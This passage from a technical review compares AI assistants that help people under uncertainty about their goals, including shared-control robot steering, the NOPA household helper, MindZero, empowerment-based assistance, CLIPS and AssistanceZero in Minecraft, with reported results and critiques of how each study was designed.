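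In narrow passages, the obstacle term also bounced the robot from side to side, and users overcorrected. The baseline inferred the goal partly from the robot's past positions, which brings back the feedback loop that Javdani and colleagues had avoided. The complaints are therefore about a system that combined fixed-strength averaging, obstacle repulsion and a goal estimate that may reinforce itself, and the study can't separate their effects.

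RT-V2 adjusts how much it intervenes by combining a prediction of the user's movement with the current key press, according to how uncertain each one is. It was trained on paths from a motion planner to predict likely movements. It helps little in open space and more near obstacles or a predicted target. Users had no collisions with it and finished faster than with HO+APF or steering alone. Its control rating was significantly higher than that of HO+APF and not significantly different from that of steering alone.

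RT-V2 differs from the baseline in its predictions, planning and safety constraints, so the result doesn't show that confidence scaling made the difference. The trials did show the weakness of confidence scaling. In 2.7% of them people ran out of time, sometimes because the controller had become overconfident about a distractor and held the robot near it, or had blocked the route the person wanted to take.

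Song and colleagues also tested RT-V2 with a monkey that steered the robot through electrodes implanted in its brain. When an obstacle appeared midway, the monkey reached the target in 79.4% of trials with RT-V2 and 57.1% without it. When the target itself jumped 40 to 60% of the way along, the monkey succeeded in 67.4% of trials with RT-V2 and 79.7% without it. The controller often already had high confidence in the old target by the time the monkey turned, so it gave its strongest help in the wrong direction. The drop in success was largest when the monkey turned late, because its prompt corrections usually came while the controller's belief could still change.

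## Simulated household and building tasks

An assistant that is unsure of a person's goal can pull a robot arm gently toward its best guess. Household help comes in whole steps, such as bringing an object or opening a door, so hedging there means choosing a step that several goals share. A home also has far more possible goals than most of the joystick and shared-table experiments, which use only a handful of objects.

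*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) presents a helper, also called NOPA, for simulated apartments. A main character, controlled by a program or a person, lays a table, loads a dishwasher, stocks a fridge, prepares a meal or gets snacks. The objects, quantities and destinations vary, giving 661 possible goals. The helper sees the whole apartment and every move the character makes, but it doesn't know the goal or even the list of chores.

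### How NOPA picks a step

NOPA tracks a sample of 20 possible goals, because checking every goal after every move would be slow. A neural network compares the apartment now with how it looked at the start and proposes goals, such as two plates and two forks on the kitchen table. A planner then works out what someone with each goal would do over the next 15 steps. If the person does something that isn't in the plan for a goal, NOPA drops that goal. When no goals are left, or after 15 steps, it draws 20 new ones.

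In one run, the person walked toward the dishwasher, and NOPA dropped the goals that involved apples and salmon, which were elsewhere. It stayed idle until the person took a fork at step 8, then went to get a plate.

The helper doesn't try to finish any of the 20 goals. It looks for a useful subgoal, which can be part of a final state (a plate on the kitchen table) or something that happens on the way there (a plate in the person's hand). Each subgoal gets a score:

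score = p × (steps saved) − (helper's steps) − 5 × (added disturbance).

Here p is the share of the sampled goals that include the subgoal. The steps saved are how much sooner the helper could achieve it than the person, with a minimum of zero. The added disturbance is how much further the apartment would be from its original state. The weights are Puig and colleagues' settings, although they list the 5 under a different symbol from the one in their formula.

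In the main example, a person has taken two forks. NOPA infers that the person wants two place settings but can't tell whether they are for the kitchen table or the coffee table, so it hands the person two plates. Suppose the helper is already holding a plate and can hand it over in 2 steps, while the person would need 8 steps to get one. The handover saves the person 6 steps whichever table is the goal, so it scores 1 × 6 − 2 = 4. Carrying the plate to the kitchen table would take the helper 5 steps, and the person would need 15 to put one there alone. If the kitchen table has a probability of 0.5, that scores 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0. The helper should hand the plate over unless the probability of the kitchen table is above 0.9.

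Taken literally, the formula hedges less well when the person is further from finishing. NOPA plans only 15 steps ahead and counts any subgoal the person would take longer to reach as needing 100 steps. Carrying the plate to the kitchen table would then score 0.5 × 95 − 5 = 42.5, so the helper would choose a table even with a 50% chance of being wrong.

The last term of the score also rewards the helper for undoing its own mistakes. For example, putting back a fork that nobody needs reduces the disturbance. If a misplaced fork counts as one change, returning it earns 5 points minus the number of steps it takes, so the helper returns it when the drawer is fewer than five steps away and no other action scores higher. Without this term, the helper was only marginally slower but caused 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the apartment, so comparing completion times alone would have missed most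 of the benefit.

### NOPA against simpler helpers

Puig and colleagues measured speedup, which is the time the person takes alone divided by the time with help, minus one. A speedup of 1 means the chore takes half as long. In 100 test episodes, set in two apartments that the network had not seen, a helper told the goal reached 1.29, which is about 44% of the time alone. NOPA had the highest speedup of the helpers that had to work the goal out, though Puig and colleagues show its speedup only in a chart. It beat all of these:

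| Helper | How it chooses what to do |
|---|---|
| Most probable goal | Takes the network's top goal at every step and follows the plan for it |
| Commonest first action | Plans for each of NOPA's sampled goals and takes the first action that most of the plans share |
| Goal-blind | Samples goals evenly, ignoring what the person has done, and works on the commonest subgoal |
| Random goal | Picks one goal at the start and keeps it |

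Puig and colleagues conclude from the first comparison that several guesses are better than one. But the helper that followed the most probable goal also lacked the step that rejects goals the person's actions don't fit, and removing that step from NOPA significantly reduced the speedup. The study didn't test a helper that combined NOPA's goal inference with a single best guess, so its results can't separate the benefit of hedging from the benefit of better guesses.

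The second comparison is more controlled because that helper used the same goal inference as NOPA. Voting on first actions can fail even when most of the goals share a subgoal. Suppose 12 of the 20 goals require a plate, but six plans fetch it from the dishwasher and six from a cupboard. If the other eight plans all start at the fridge, the helper goes to the fridge. Scoring subgoals avoids this because all 12 plans count toward getting a plate.

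Ten people with no experience of the system then took the place of the programmed character. They did 40 trials over 10 chores, either alone or with one of three helpers (NOPA, the most-probable-goal helper or the random-goal helper), without knowing which helper they had. The helpers ranked in the same order as before. NOPA did about as well with people as with the program (p = 0.40), but each method had only one trial per chore, which is too few to detect a modest difference. Puig and colleagues report no ratings from the participants.

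### One guess or several with the same planner

A later experiment comes closer to the missing comparison. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept NOPA's way of scoring subgoals but replaced its goal inference with a small language model. The model reads a record of the person's actions and lists several possible goals with a probability for each.

Nobody tells the model the true goals during training. For each list, it receives the reward

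Σ q × log(P(goal) × P(actions given goal)) − Σ q × log q,

where q is the probability it gave to each goal. The first sum rewards goals that are plausible for a household and explain what the person did. The second is the entropy of the list, which rewards spreading the probability out. Suppose two goals explain the actions equally well and each contributes −2 to the first sum. Putting all the probability on one of them earns −2, and an even split earns −2 + 0.69 = −1.31. If one goal contributes −1 and the other −3, the best list gives them 0.88 and 0.12, which is what Bayes' rule would give. Without the entropy term, the model would earn the most by putting everything on the likelier goal.

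Zhang and colleagues tested the trained model in NOPA's apartments, and then retrained it with one part of the method changed at a time.

| Helper | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| Without the check that a goal is plausible for a household | 17.0% |
| One goal instead of several | 10.3% |
| Several goals, but no entropy term in training | 5.2% |
| The same language model before training | 2.3% |
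| A random goal | −2.2% |

These speedups aren't comparable with NOPA's, partly because this helper couldn't see the whole apartment. Within the table, though, listing several goals gave nearly twice the speedup of guessing one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to committing too early in a chore, when the person has done too little to show which goal they have.

The model in the 5.2% row could list several goals, but nothing in its training discouraged overconfidence, and it helped less than the model limited to one guess. Listing several goals gives little protection if nearly all the weight is on one of them.

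Changing the guess too often can also make a helper useless. On a grid where a person brings two colored blocks together, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, two much larger models, gave no speedup. Their predicted goals changed so often that the helper kept switching direction and never picked up a block before the task ended. Liu and colleagues' virtual robot did well while constantly updating its best guess, but that guess was right about three-quarters of the time. In the apartments, Gemini-3-Flash gave a 17.7% speedup, nearly as much as the trained model.

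Twelve people then did four household chores each. The trained model gave them a speedup of 19.7%, Gemini-3-Flash 23.4% and the untrained model 2.6%. The difference between the first two was not significant (p = 0.24). Zhang and colleagues didn't test the single-guess version with these participants, so the direct evidence that several guesses work better than one comes only from simulated people.

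### Helping without guessing a goal

The goal-free assistant in *AvE* maximizes the person's empowerment. In its simplest form, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person could reach within some number of steps. In one example, a robot controls four doors, and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers the wrong goal opens B, while a robot that maximizes empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because A is too small for the person, and D closed because D leads to the same place as C.

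The strongest argument for this approach is that an assistant that doesn't guess the person's goal can't act on a wrong guess. *AvE* tests the approach on a grid where heavy blocks surround a simulated person on all four sides and the assistant can move the blocks. Each row of the table covers 100 trials with random goals, and the average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
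|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

In the failures, the assistant moved a block onto the person's goal. The person stood beside the block with nothing useful left to do, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and the trial ran to its limit of 1,000 steps. Empowerment avoided this failure but took nearly twice as long as goal inference with the right candidates. The paper suggests combining the two, since an assistant that switched to empowerment when the person got stuck would move the block away and free them.

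Twenty people also tried the idea in Lunar Lander, the rocket game that McMahan and colleagues later used. A software copilot learned by trial and error to adjust their controls, with or without a bonus for keeping the rocket easy to steer. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained with the bonus and 17% with the one trained without it (p < 0.0001). They agreed more strongly that the copilot trained with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 out of 7). They rated their control higher with it (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

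As in McMahan and colleagues' test, steadying the rocket helped wherever the landing site was. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot hovered and wouldn't let the player land, because landing, like finishing most tasks, closes off options.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to larger problems. Its assistant learns to predict future states with and without knowing the person's latest action, and it earns more reward when knowing the action changes the prediction more. With simulated partners in one layout of Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, it scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random, 39 for one that inferred the person's rewards and 5 for the earlier empowerment method. The last two scored below the random assistant, which suggests they were weak baselines, so the result is little evidence of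 how empowerment compares with good goal inference.

The paper proves that empowerment gives a lower bound on the person's average reward if the assistant looks far enough ahead. The average is over goals spread evenly across every state the person could reach, so the theorem can hold even if the assistant is of little use for the few goals that people have in a kitchen. The paper also warns that empowerment can conflict with what someone wants. For example, a family with a new child has fewer options for vacations, and an assistant that protected those options would be working against the parents.

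This helps explain why the goal-blind helper did badly in Puig and colleagues' apartments. On the grid, blocks hemmed in the person, so clearing almost any path was useful. In the apartments, the person can already reach everything, and the helper saves time by bringing the right objects. By a count from the published chore definitions, more goals need apples and salmon than any other objects, but each appears in only 223 of the 661 goals. A helper that brought one of them without watching the person would be wrong about two-thirds of the time.

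Puig and colleagues conclude that a home helper needs to infer goals while it is helping. However, their goal-blind helper was only a rough stand-in for empowerment, because it counted how often a subgoal came up across random goals and did not measure how many states the person could reach. NOPA keeps some of the benefit of goal-blind help, because it favors steps that serve most of the sampled goals while it is unsure and moves to goal-specific help as the evidence builds up.

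### Instructions that leave the goal open

People often say what they want, but their requests may also leave the goal unclear. CLIPS, the 2024 assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested in the gem world, forms a belief about the person's goal from both their actions and their words, then applies the expected-cost rule to that belief.

CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both partners and mentions only a few steps of it. For each possible plan, a language model estimates how likely the person's words would be if they had steps from that plan in mind. CLIPS multiplies that by the probability of the person's movements under the plan. Suppose the person's route makes the yellow gem three times as likely as the blue one, and their request for a key is twice as likely if they want the yellow gem. The odds are then 6 to 1 in favor of the yellow gem, a probability of 0.86.

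Like Javdani and colleagues' system, CLIPS doesn't use its own moves as evidence of the person's goal. If it did, an assistant that had stood still so far might conclude that the goal needed no help.

In one problem, the person asks for a yellow key while walking to a red one. Three gems on the left remain possible goals, and CLIPS picks up the yellow key on that side without deciding which gem the person wants. In a simulated home, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and CLIPS has to infer that they want three of each.

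The baselines each left out part of the evidence. One used only the person's words and another only their actions. A literal listener carried out the request without considering the goal. GPT-4V, a 2023 model that reads images and text, was given the request and a picture of the gem world. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested 30 problems in the gem world and 25 in the home. For each assistant, the table gives the share of its chosen help that was the best available and the length of the resulting plan relative to the plan with CLIPS.

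| Assistant | Gem world: right help | Gem world: plan length | Home: right help | Home: plan length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 97% | 1.00 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 90% | 1.26 | 59% | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 43% | 1.68 | 61% | 1.30 |
| Literal listener (efficient version in the gem world) | 65% | 1.55 | 64% | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 39% | – | – | – |

The words-only and actions-only versions also averaged over their beliefs, so the gaps reflect the value of better evidence rather than hedging. The relevant comparison for hedging is with the goal-sampling assistant described earlier, which was less safe when the likely gems called for different help.

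Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also showed the gem problems to 100 people, who judged which gems the player might want and how the robot should help. The participants' average answers correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93 for the goals and 0.96 for the help. CLIPS's answers were closer to the group average than the typical participant's, which correlated with it at 0.85 and 0.87. Participants chose the right help 83% of the time. They were onlookers, and the player was simulated, so the study has no ratings from anyone whom CLIPS helped.

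CLIPS checks every possible goal in turn. This works for four gems or a dozen chores, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that it stops working when there are many more goals.

### Building a house that only the person can see

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a transparent blueprint that the assistant can't see. The site is 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and each cell can hold one of ten kinds of block, counting air. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

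There are too many possible houses for an assistant to list, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the probability of each kind of block in every cell. If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability p, it can expect p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points for placing it, which is positive when p is above one half. Because the network makes a prediction for each cell, the assistant can be sure of the floor while it still has no idea about the roof.

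The network also predicts what the person will do next. The assistant simulates many sequences of moves, both its own and the person's, and chooses the action that does best across them. Unlike hindsight optimization, this search doesn't assume the goal is about to become known.

The assistant often started with the foundation, digging out the inside after the person marked the outline. This takes very little knowledge of the finished house. Later it inferred a roof's shape from the person's first blocks and completed the roof while they built something else. Decorations need much more specific information, so the assistant has to leave more of them to the person.

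The assistant also made mistakes and undid them. In one case it built the walls too tall. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the rest.

An assistant that takes each move at face value can easily mistake a short wall for the start of a tall one, because both begin with the same rows. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if every sensible move toward one goal is also sensible for another, the robot can't become certain of the first goal from a single such move, however reliably the person acts. In their block game, the shape was finished before the person could object. In Minecraft, someone who wanted a taller wall would not break a block, so breaking one gives the assistant evidence against that goal, which placing blocks could not do.

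Penalizing wrong blocks can also make an assistant build too little. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained one with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, most of its early blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their best tuned version placed 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero.

They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in ways modeled on current AI products. The first learned to predict the builder's next action and took it only when it was highly confident. The second was the same model, trained further to imitate an expert human helper. All three worked with a simulated builder.

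| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's next action | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Like blending in the feeding study, the next-action predictor acted only when its confidence was high, so it helped very little. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hedging, because AssistanceZero also learned from the results of its actions and planned ahead, and no version of it committed to the single most likely house.

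Sixteen people then played the game themselves. Each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice, and the other four were, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. They weren't told anything about their helpers. They placed or broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05).

Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. In their comments, they praised the way AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, it removed several wrong blocks after the person had broken one or two.
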